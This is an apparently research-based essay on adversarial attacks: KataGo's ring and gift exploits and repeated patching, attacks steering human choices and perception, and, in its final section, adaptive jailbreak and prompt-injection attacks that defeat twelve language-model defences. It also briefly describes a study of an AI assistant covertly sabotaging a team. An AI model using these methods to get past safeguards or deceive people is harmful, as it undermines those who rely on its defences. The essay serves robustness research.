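| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Unpatched | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Unpatched | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
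| Unpatched | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 visits. At ten million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary's win rate at ten million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable for a player so much weaker at ordinary Go.

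The results for the unpatched version matter because the patch created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever moves next loses stones, so the player should pass, but the patched KataGo couldn't. A separate adversary learned to set up these positions. It beat the patched version but lost to the original, whereas the ring adversary beat both.

Training the final adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. That is probably an overestimate, because Wang and colleagues used a minimum estimate of KataGo's computing power. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits. The final adversary played about a million games in training, less than 2% of the number KataGo played in its own.

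Search helped KataGo. Pelrine picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the adversary had also learned from playing against deeper search. In games it won against KataGo with ten million visits, the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture, compared with about six at the lower setting, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the threat. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion.

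The adversary also made basic mistakes. In four of the ten losses Pelrine examined, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo save the ring. This sometimes happened because the adversary modelled KataGo as a player without search and so predicted no defence.

### A weak player that beats a strong one

Wang and colleagues put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

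Game theorists call the circle of adversary, KataGo and human players non-transitive. Ordinary ratings assume that no such circles exist. KataGo's rating implies that a 17-kyu player has practically no chance against it, which is correct for nearly every 17-kyu player but not for the adversary. Gleave and colleagues found the same pattern with the robots. The blocker on the ground beat the runner that could see it but lost to the blinded runner, which was worse against normal opponents.

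### Other programs, and a human player

Wang and colleagues also ran the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 5 of 142 games against ELF OpenGo and 8 of 132 against Leela Zero. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The adversary was also at a disadvantage, because its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than those of the program it was playing.

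Pelrine did much better by hand. According to *Human games*, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on the same server. In the remaining game he captured the ring as planned, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a head start with which a top professional would be expected to beat anyone.

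Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and he beat both Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, though the comparison is loose because Leela Zero could use up to 40,000 visits in those games. The gap is still large enough to suggest that Pelrine had learned the general idea of the attack, while the adversary relied more on KataGo's particular behavior.

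Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, a strong Chinese program. *Adversarial policies in Go* records that Pelrine later learned a second computer-discovered strategy, the "gift attack", and beat KataGo with that too.

### What depended on a fixed victim

The search for the ring attack depended heavily on KataGo staying the same. The adversary needed about a million games, and during each stage of training it played against a network that was not updated. It could also query that network while planning its moves. Some of what it learned was specific to the network it trained against. For example, as the first adversary got better at making the newest KataGo pass, its win rate against an older KataGo fell to around 22%, even though the older one was weaker.

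In the Reddit discussion, Gleave called this the more compelling criticism of the work and conceded that many real systems might learn from being exploited. Wu asked in the same discussion whether KataGo, if trained on such positions and then frozen again, would be safe only from the old adversary or from new ones too. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later tested several such defences.

People can sometimes find a weakness without this kind of access. Wu described a complicated opening, the "flying dagger", that several superhuman programs misplayed because they had rarely explored it in training. Experienced players could study its lines and use them to beat the programs. KataGo avoided most of the trouble only because its developers added examples of the opening by hand. The players benefited from facing programs that stayed the same between games, but they didn't need to query a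 network or play a million games.

Once the ring attack was known, Pelrine could use it without KataGo's network or a private copy of the program he was playing. He beat Leela Zero, which had its own network and training history and had never played the adversary. Learning from past losses to the attack could not have protected Leela Zero in the first game he won, because it had no such losses yet.

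Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, which did not learn between games, so he could keep using the same plan. If its operator had retrained it after the first few losses, Pelrine might have had to change the plan or look for a new one. His first win is therefore better evidence about attacks on a defender that updates than the other 13 are.

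## Would people be as exploitable if they could not learn?

Some of KataGo's defenders on LessWrong suspected that a professional might look as weak as KataGo if an attacker could replay the same day with them millions of times. Nobody can run that test, because people remember earlier attempts and play too slowly. The ring adversary's million or so training games would take a person about 114 years without a break, at an hour per game.

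Researchers have therefore attacked people indirectly. They build a computer model of how people behave, look for inputs that mislead it, and try those inputs on real people. An attacker can copy and reset the model freely, but the attack works on people only to the extent that the model resembles them.

### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, ran the experiment closest to the attack on KataGo. They collected records of people playing a simple game with no adversary, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice from the game so far. They then froze the network's weights, trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning, and ran the adversary on new people recruited online. They considered it "unfeasible" to train the adversary on people directly, because people respond slowly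 and the training needs too many examples.

The network's weights were fixed, but it imitated players who learn. It kept a running summary of earlier choices and rewards, which affected its next choice. The real players could also learn during the game.

In the first game, the player repeatedly chooses one of two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary decides before each choice which squares will pay. It tries to make the player favour one square, the target. It can't make the target pay more often, because each square must pay exactly 25 times over the game.

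Players see the result only for the square they choose, and the adversary learned to exploit this. In one simulation, it rewarded the target several times in a row until the simulated player settled on it, then used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing that square. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after trying the other square without success, so the adversary assigned rewards to the other square just after each failed attempt.

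The second game tests self-control. Players press the space bar when they see a common signal and hold back when they see a rare one, which appears in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary set only the order of the signals, without access to players' responses. It put more of the rare signals towards the end, when players in the original data had made more mistakes.

In the third game, an investor receives 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and can pass any share of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples that share, and the trustee decides how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings played the trustee. It repaid generously at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

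| Game | People used to build the model | People who faced the adversary | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices on the target | 50% if players chose evenly |
| Self-control | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 with a random order |
| Trust | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned significantly more | A trustee that repaid at random |

In the first game, the adversary had steered 76.4% of the network's choices to the target, so most of the effect carried over to people it had not encountered in training. The attack was specific to human behaviour. When Dezfouli and colleagues ran the same adversary against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, it steered only 55.2% of choices to the target. An adversary trained against Q-learning steered 73.4%. The effect in the second game was much smaller, at about two extra errors in 350 trials.

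These figures are hard to compare with KataGo's losses because the 70% measures how far the adversary moved people's choices, not how much money they lost. The game also complicates the idea that people are safer because they learn. In this game, learning made people exploitable, since the adversary could not have steered someone who ignored the rewards and picked squares at random. But the players had no chance to discover that the game was rigged and then play again. Someone whose trustee kept everything in round ten would probably invest more cautiously in a second game, but the experiment didn't test this.

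The averages also hide differences between people. In a similar pair of games, George, Iyer and colleagues found in *Attractor Inversion* that 36% of people resisted the manipulation. A person's behaviour beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of −0.60.

A better model of people seems to make an attack more effective. *Learning to Lie* (2025) tested an AI assistant that behaved normally for ten rounds of a team task and then tried to damage the team's decisions for fifteen. An assistant guided by a machine-learned model of the team significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams. The effect of one guided by a hand-built psychological model on 12 other teams was weaker and could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The difference between the two assistants was significant, but the samples are small.

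People can also stop listening to a model. *Position* (2025), which discusses attacks on people who follow AI advice, argues that such attacks are self-limiting because users stop trusting a model that keeps misleading them and ignore it. KataGo had no comparable way to treat an opponent with more caution.

### Pictures that people misread

A person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second has no time to study the attack, so vision experiments with such brief viewing come closer to testing someone who can't adapt. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs so that they fooled ten image classifiers at once. They expected this to make the changes more likely to work on a system they couldn't access, in this case the human brain. The changes were visible but small, at most 32 steps on a brightness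 scale of 0 to 255.

Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture to people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random noise, and asked them to choose between two labels such as cat and dog. Of the 35 people who saw the cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. Any added pattern might make a picture harder to read, so they also tested pictures with the same patterns added upside down. Of the 35 people, 22 were less accurate with the pattern the right way up than with it upside down.

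Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, describe an experiment of the same design and size, and estimate that the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down patterns. The pictures in the 2018 study fooled two classifiers that hadn't been used to make them, with success rates between 57% and 89%. As with people, the attacker had no direct access to those classifiers, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

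With unlimited time, people generally saw the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain may correct itself through feedback connections that the classifiers lack, which would make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to different changes that an attacker can't find by studying these classifiers. The second explanation is essentially the LessWrong argument about replaying a professional, and the experiment can't rule it out.

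Later work found some influence even without a time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of one picture, altered towards different categories, and asked, for example, which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. With changes of at most two brightness steps, people gave the intended answer 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network that the attackers had not used to make the pictures. The effect on people was reliable across 389 participants, but a slight preference between two omelettes is a much weaker effect than mistaking one for a cat.

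*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports a far larger effect from attacking networks that had trained on attacked pictures and so resisted small changes better than ordinary networks do. At the largest change tested in the main experiment, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the attack aimed for one of nine categories, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, and varying this between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

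Changes of the same size hardly affected people when an ordinary network guided the changes. Anyone who had tested only those changes would have concluded that human vision was very robust. Disrupting people still took a change about twice as large as disrupting the more robust networks to the same degree. Gaziv and colleagues note that nobody can attack the human visual system with full knowledge of how it works, so they made this comparison with networks that the attack had not used directly.

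It is debatable whether these people made mistakes. If someone alters a photograph of a dog until most viewers see a bird, "bird" may be a fair description of the new picture. Elsayed and colleagues anticipated this problem and said that anyone trying to fool people who have no time limit would need a better source of correct answers than human judgement. Go doesn't have this problem, because the rules determine whether KataGo has lost its stones.

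### How well the models stand in for people

An attacker who trains on KataGo's own network knows what KataGo is likely to play, whereas a model used to train an attack on people may stop predicting them accurately when the inputs become strange. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push their network into situations absent from the original data, where its predictions are poor. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) found this problem in models of monkey neurons, which were fitted to the neurons' responses to ordinary pictures and failed to predict their responses to deceptive ones.

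*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely robust image classifiers match people. The researchers generated 1,008 pictures on which two classifiers confidently disagreed and asked 60 people, with no time limit, which of the two labels fitted better. Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), but the design forced an average of 50% because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers. In a fairer test, 17 other classifiers that had no part in making the pictures agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Attacks built on such classifiers will probably miss some human weaknesses and find some weaknesses that people don't have.

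One remedy is to model a particular person. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected about 470 answers from each of 246 people identifying ambiguous handwritten digits. Adjusting a network to one person's answers improved its predictions of that person by about 5% over a network fitted to the whole group. The researchers then used pairs of these personal networks to create digits that two particular people would read differently, and succeeded more often than with randomly chosen images. This is, in a sense, an attack on a copy of one person, but the copy comes from a few hundred answers about digits, whereas KataGo's attackers had the program itself.

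### The amateur who beat the adversary

The ring adversary beats KataGo and loses to people, but this may not settle whether people share KataGo's weakness. *Human games* reports that Tony Wang, the novice on the research team, won two games against the ring adversary, by 65.5 and 36.5 points, and two against the earlier adversary that relied on the pass trick, by more than 250 points each.

*Human games* acknowledges that the adversary was modelling KataGo and not Wang, but predicts that it would have lost to him even with an accurate model of his play, because it also does badly against other versions of KataGo. I find this plausible, because the adversary had learned to set up one particular mistake, and predicting Wang's moves better wouldn't have taught it to play Go well.

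A new adversary trained against a fixed copy of Wang would almost certainly learn to beat him, but it would need only the ordinary good play of any decent Go program. To learn whether people have flaws like the one Wang and colleagues found in KataGo, researchers would need a copy of a top professional and an adversary that beat the copy while still losing to amateurs.

### Blunders a person would not make

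*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* uses a standard that does not require copying anyone. A program is "human-robust" if its opponents can't make it commit game-losing blunders that a person would not. In its hypothetical test, an observer who knows everything about a game can hand some of the program's decisions to a person with ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without knowing what happens next, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result.

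The observer chooses when the person steps in, because a person who had to spot the danger unaided would already need to understand the program's weaknesses. The person must also have a good reason for the move. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, a habit that might happen to stop an attack, but they would lose this protection as soon as they learned to play better.

None of the programs in the study met the standard, including those that had trained against earlier attacks. The researchers judge that an amateur could defend against their attacks "virtually 100% of the time". Against a ring attack, the amateur would only have to capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. Another attack relies on the program offering two stones it has no reason to give away, and a person would keep them.

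The standard is good for identifying failures that people could prevent, which is useful when a program replaces a person. But it covers only positions where the program fails, not those where a person would. An amateur who can save KataGo's ring would lose to KataGo in almost any ordinary game, and might have strange weaknesses that nobody has looked for. A program's failure to be human-robust therefore doesn't show that people are less exploitable overall.

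The standard is also harder to apply to pictures. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* suggests that image classifiers probably fail it when small changes to a photograph fool them, because researchers suspect that such changes barely affect people. Gaziv and colleagues' results weaken that assumption for the larger changes they tested.

People have systematic weaknesses, and an attacker can find some of them by studying a model. The measured effects range from a 2-point shift in preference to a complete change in what most viewers report seeing, and attacks developed on a better model might have larger effects. But no experiment has given an attacker the same access to a person that Wang and colleagues had to KataGo, so nobody knows how exploitable a professional Go player would be under those conditions. The evidence that people would do better than KataGo is strongest for the ring attack,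 which an amateur can stop with a simple capture.

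## Go: do repairs against known attacks stop new ones?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it to handle ring attacks. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original attack, tested the repaired program by training new adversaries against it. They also tried two defences of their own: nine alternating rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. New ring attacks beat all three programs, although some of those attacks stopped working when the program searched more.

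Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because defence ought to be easier there. The programs already play far better than people, and each turn allows only a limited set of moves. In a zero-sum game, a program doesn't have to give up ordinary strength to resist attacks. The researchers also knew which attack to stop, and a short explanation is enough to teach a novice to stop it.

### Training on known attack positions

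KataGo learns mostly from games against itself. From December 2022, its developers started 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Online players kept finding other kinds of ring, and the developers added those too, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

This was enough to stop the original adversary. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against that adversary without any search. But after further training against the network, the adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. The retrained adversary formed its ring in the middle of one side instead of in the corner.

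Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. Since the change in December 2022, these had trained on 3.3 and 4.7 times as much game data as the May 2023 network:

| KataGo network | New adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
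| December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Same ring adversary | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Same larger-ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The gift adversary started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build rings. The researchers hoped this would make it explore more widely, and it did find a different attack. *Positional adversarial training*, also on the project's website, follows a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary had a group at the top of the board that should have died. At move 344, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones. KataGo would normally have taken one stone back, but the superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The adversary used the delay to make a second eye, which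 saved the group. KataGo made the same mistake on the left side 22 moves later and lost the game.

The repairs probably did not create this weakness, because Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions. The adversary's win rate drops sharply once KataGo searches with more than 1,024 visits. The damage always follows the gift within a few moves, so a fairly modest search can find it. In a ring attack, by contrast, the losing move may come long before the capture, and the adversary can delay the capture further by giving its surrounding stones more liberties.

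In February 2024, after the researchers had reported both attacks, KataGo's developers added positions from them to its training. The repairs worked against those attacks. The gift adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits, and the December ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by a single V100 graphics processor). It learned to build a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of its games against the May 2024 network, which had taken about 41,500 GPU-days to train.

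The win rates in the table don't fall steadily as KataGo trains on more attacks, partly because some adversaries are better than others. The larger-ring adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against that network won only 27%, despite almost four times as much additional training. Testing with that adversary alone would have made the network look harder to exploit than it was.

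Tseng and colleagues report that further training raised the original adversary's win rate against the first defence from 0% to 92%, using 8% as much compute as the defence. KataGo was probably searching fairly little in those games, since no new ring adversary won more than 75% of games at 4,096 visits. The 8% seems to be the adversary's training after the original attack (about 1,450 GPU-days) divided by all of KataGo's training between December 2022 and May 2024 (about 18,400 GPU-days). Nearly all of that KataGo training was ordinary practice, so the percentage is a poor guide to how much effort a dedicated repair would take.

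Pelrine also tried to copy the new attacks by hand. The gift attack worked for him when KataGo did not search, but not at 256 or 512 visits. The December ring attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. He succeeded with the larger ring on his third attempt, against the same network at 4,096 visits. So training on attack positions had not removed every attack that a person could learn.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

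For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with KataGo's 2022 network and the original ring adversary. In each round, they first retrained KataGo. It played 18% of its training games against a fixed copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself to keep its general skill. They then trained the adversary against a fixed copy of the repaired KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo was slightly weaker at ordinary Go but still clearly superhuman.

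In each round of repair, KataGo at 256 visits soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, and it continued to beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, though, even against opponents that played badly and relied on one trick. With only 4 visits, it remained vulnerable throughout.

The ninth adversary, trained against the final KataGo, won 59% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against more than 512. Its rings enclosed a small diamond-shaped group, whereas earlier adversaries had put larger groups inside the ring or moved the ring towards the centre. A person who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo seems to have learned each variation more or less separately.

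The adversary kept changing its rings, as the LessWrong commenter imagined. Contrary to the commenter's scenario, KataGo didn't forget the earlier ones, because games from all previous rounds stayed in its training data.

In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly whenever KataGo used at least 16 visits. The ninth adversary then beat the KataGo versions from all three rounds, so ending the experiment after round eight could have wrongly suggested that the repairs had worked. Tseng and colleagues think the three earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first attack that worked at all. Two of them had also received relatively little training.

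The ninth adversary had inherited practice against every intermediate version of KataGo, an advantage that an outside attacker might lack. The researchers therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final version. One started from the early adversary that had not yet learned to build rings. It learned a ring attack anyway and won 81% of its games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished ring adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

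This is the best evidence in the study that repeated repair gives protection, at least when KataGo has time to search and the attacker has only the final version. It doesn't show that such an attacker would always fail. Both adversaries were improving little by the end, but the original adversary had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat a deeper search. The ninth adversary's results show that KataGo still had a weakness at high visits that an attacker could find.

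The ninth adversary also won 36% of its games against KataGo's official December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, although it had never trained against that network. The two programs had different repairs but still had enough in common for one attack to beat both.

### What attack and repair cost

Finding new attacks took far more computing than learning to resist them:

| Round | Repairing KataGo (GPU-days) | Training the next adversary (GPU-days) |
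|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |

The repairs took 282 GPU-days in total, and the attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Some of the repair time was unnecessary, since in the first round KataGo stopped improving against the adversary after 14 of its 61 GPU-days. A repair starts with a working attack to practise against, whereas a new adversary has to find KataGo's remaining weaknesses.

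The ratio is approximate. Tseng and colleagues estimate that a better training schedule could have saved 420 GPU-days in round four, which would have reduced the ratio to about 17. They also stopped some adversaries early to save computing time, so the table doesn't show whether attacks needed more computing time from one round to the next.

The same paper reports that the ninth adversary took 26% as much compute as the program it beat. The 26% figure includes KataGo's original training, which took about 21,700 GPU-days, whereas the factor of 18 covers only the additional work during the nine rounds. An attacker can therefore beat a finished program once with much less compute than it took to build, but a defender who wants to find and repair weaknesses before anyone else finds them will use most of the repair compute on attacks.

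Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, even though the repairs take little compute, because an attacker needs only one method that the defender hasn't dealt with. They suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, or for training methods that learn more from each example. A defender could also save the compute spent searching for attacks by waiting for attackers to use them, but would have to lose some games first.

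*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary on LessWrong, says that new attacks took more compute to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. This is true of the ring attacks that kept working against deep search, counting all training from random weights. The original attack took 2,223 GPU-days, the larger-ring attack 3,671 and the ninth adversary 7,337. But the gift adversary took only 1,865, and one of the two adversaries trained separately against the final KataGo took 1,401. Attackers can also build on earlier adversaries. Someone who already had the one from May 2023 needed only 293 more GPU-days for the larger-ring attack.

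### Repair in batches

Over the nine rounds, KataGo and its adversary took turns training, each against a frozen version of the other. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a developer repairs a program and then leaves it unchanged until someone has developed a new attack. It doesn't test a program that learns during the attack.

The ring adversary trained against the December 2023 network comes closest to an exception. Over several months, the researchers kept replacing its opponent with newer KataGo networks, 17 in all. Those updates weren't a response to this adversary, since KataGo was not yet training on positions from its games. The finished adversary could beat these networks and later ones until KataGo started training on its positions and its win rate collapsed. Routine updates had thus given KataGo little protection from this attack, but a targeted repair stopped it.

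Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an adversary is still training as another possible way to achieve robustness, but they did not test any. Such updates might force the adversary to start again before it had learned a successful attack. The nine rounds don't show how often that would happen, because each adversary could train for hundreds of GPU-days against an unchanging KataGo.

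### Changing the network

The third defence tested Wu's theory that KataGo misjudges rings because its network passes information mainly between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a transformer and trained the new program from scratch without any attack positions, so the experiment tested the network's design rather than learning from known attacks.

The new program was strong enough to win two of three games against professionals and reach ninth place on a public Go server. But a ring adversary trained further against it won 78% of games even when the program used 65,536 visits. The original adversary, without retraining, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the new ring attacks to carry out.

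The researchers also built a small ring position on an 11×11 board, where a network should find it easier to process the whole board. Black was winning, but the transformer program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average with 512 visits. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly. The large distances on a full board are therefore probably not the whole problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be responsible, since a program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never need to learn how rings work. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

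Combining two types of layer has produced more encouraging results. *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a network that alternates KataGo-style layers with transformer layers to a conventional network of the same depth. Both networks were trained on a million games between strong amateurs, then played the original ring adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 70.44% of its games against the conventional network and 23.91% against the mixed one.

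The two networks had the same training data, so the difference is good evidence that the mixed design handles these positions better. Ju, Wu and colleagues report the same result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, and an improvement in recognising ladders from 59.15% to 80.01%. But neither paper reports training a new adversary against ResTNet. The researchers used a static attack that had never been trained against either network.

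KataGo's history shows that we can learn little about new attacks from such a test. Its May 2023 network lost 5.9% of games to the original adversary without search, but 47% at 4,096 visits after the adversary had trained against it. ResTNet might do better than that, but we can't tell how much better from the 23.91% figure.

Results from other reinforcement-learning tasks also suggest that each defence should be tested with an attack tuned to it. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences against 432 versions of one attack, each trained with different settings. The most damaging 5% of versions for one defence had little overlap with the most damaging 5% for another. A tester who chose the best settings against one defence and reused them on the others would have underestimated how vulnerable those were.

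### KataGo since 2024

It is unclear whether KataGo's current networks still lose to ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues tested the May 2024 network, which was then the strongest of its size. KataGo's developers had already begun releasing larger and stronger networks, but the researchers did not test those because their attack software would have needed substantial changes to run them.

KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* says that the Go analysis service has switched to KataGo's strongest transformer network, which makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The article doesn't mention ring attacks. The earlier transformer program lost to them, so using a transformer doesn't remove the weakness by itself. However, that program was much weaker than KataGo and had never trained on ring positions.

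No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained ring adversary against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The three official networks that the researchers attacked, from May 2023 to May 2024, all resisted the original ring adversary but lost a large share of games to new ones. Until someone repeats that test on a newer network, its success against the published attacks would be weak evidence that the problem is gone.

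## Language models: how much do success rates change when attackers adapt?

Researchers have often used static attacks to test language models' defences, much as the ResTNet researchers tested their Go network. These defences are meant to stop jailbreaks (requests worded to get a forbidden answer) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material the model reads). In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues measured how much tests with static attacks can miss.

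### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Three of the twelve defences add text to the model's prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that a computer search found to discourage harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text.

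The remaining two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret test task along with the suspicious text, and flags the text if it distracts the model from the task. MELON runs an agent (a model that can act as well as answer) a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instructions for those actions probably came from planted text.

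For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attack, picking those they thought most likely to work. Every attack repeats a loop of proposing a prompt, scoring the victim's response, keeping the best attempts and using them to write new ones. They tried a gradient attack only on RPO. In their reinforcement-learning attack, a language model makes five attempts in a session, and its weights change as it learns what succeeds. In their search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another rates the results from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries to the victim. The fourth kind came from people in an online contest.

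The search attack gives the clearest comparison with a static one. It used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads planted text. AgentDojo comes with a ready-made attack template, which is the same whatever the defence. These are the attack success rates for two of the models:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
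|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A tester who used only the template would have concluded that the model needed no protection, and could not have told whether a defence helped. The search attack succeeded against the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced that to about half, which was not enough to make the model safe.

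PIGuard also held up best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it flagged so much harmless text that the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Training a model on known attacks can greatly reduce the success rate of static attacks while barely affecting adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist template-based injections. The training cut the AgentDojo template's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the search attack's rate fell only from 100% to 96%. Similarly, KataGo's May 2023 network stopped the original ring adversary but lost to a retrained one.

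The reinforcement-learning attack also beat the other defences, succeeding 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It got past Data Sentinel every time and switched the model to the attacker's task, which the model did with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. Data Sentinel's developers had tested it against some adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none, so a test described as adaptive may still use a weak attack.

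Keeping MELON secret from the attacker mattered less than one might expect. With Llama 3.3 70B as the target model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about the defence, and in 95% once Nasr and colleagues described the defence to the attacking model.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers some advantages that an outsider might not have. In the filter tests, for example, the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because the attacking model sometimes learned to fool the automatic judge instead of the target model.

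### The human contest

More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes, and between them they beat all 40 challenges, which were based on AgentDojo. They could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt, but the organisers hid the models' names and did not say which challenges had a defence.

In all 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison was uneven because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search attack ran only once. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, and the search attack did better than the other two. It was therefore roughly as good as a single committed attacker, and anyone who tested with it alone would have judged nearly a third of these scenarios safe.

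The contest also produced much lower figures. Only 0.4% of attacks submitted against GPT-5 Mini with low reasoning and Spotlighting worked, but attackers still beat the challenge. A developer could truthfully report either result.

### Adaptation or just more attempts?

Unlike the template, the search attack could change its wording in response to the defence and make up to 800 attempts. The table can't show how much each advantage contributed.

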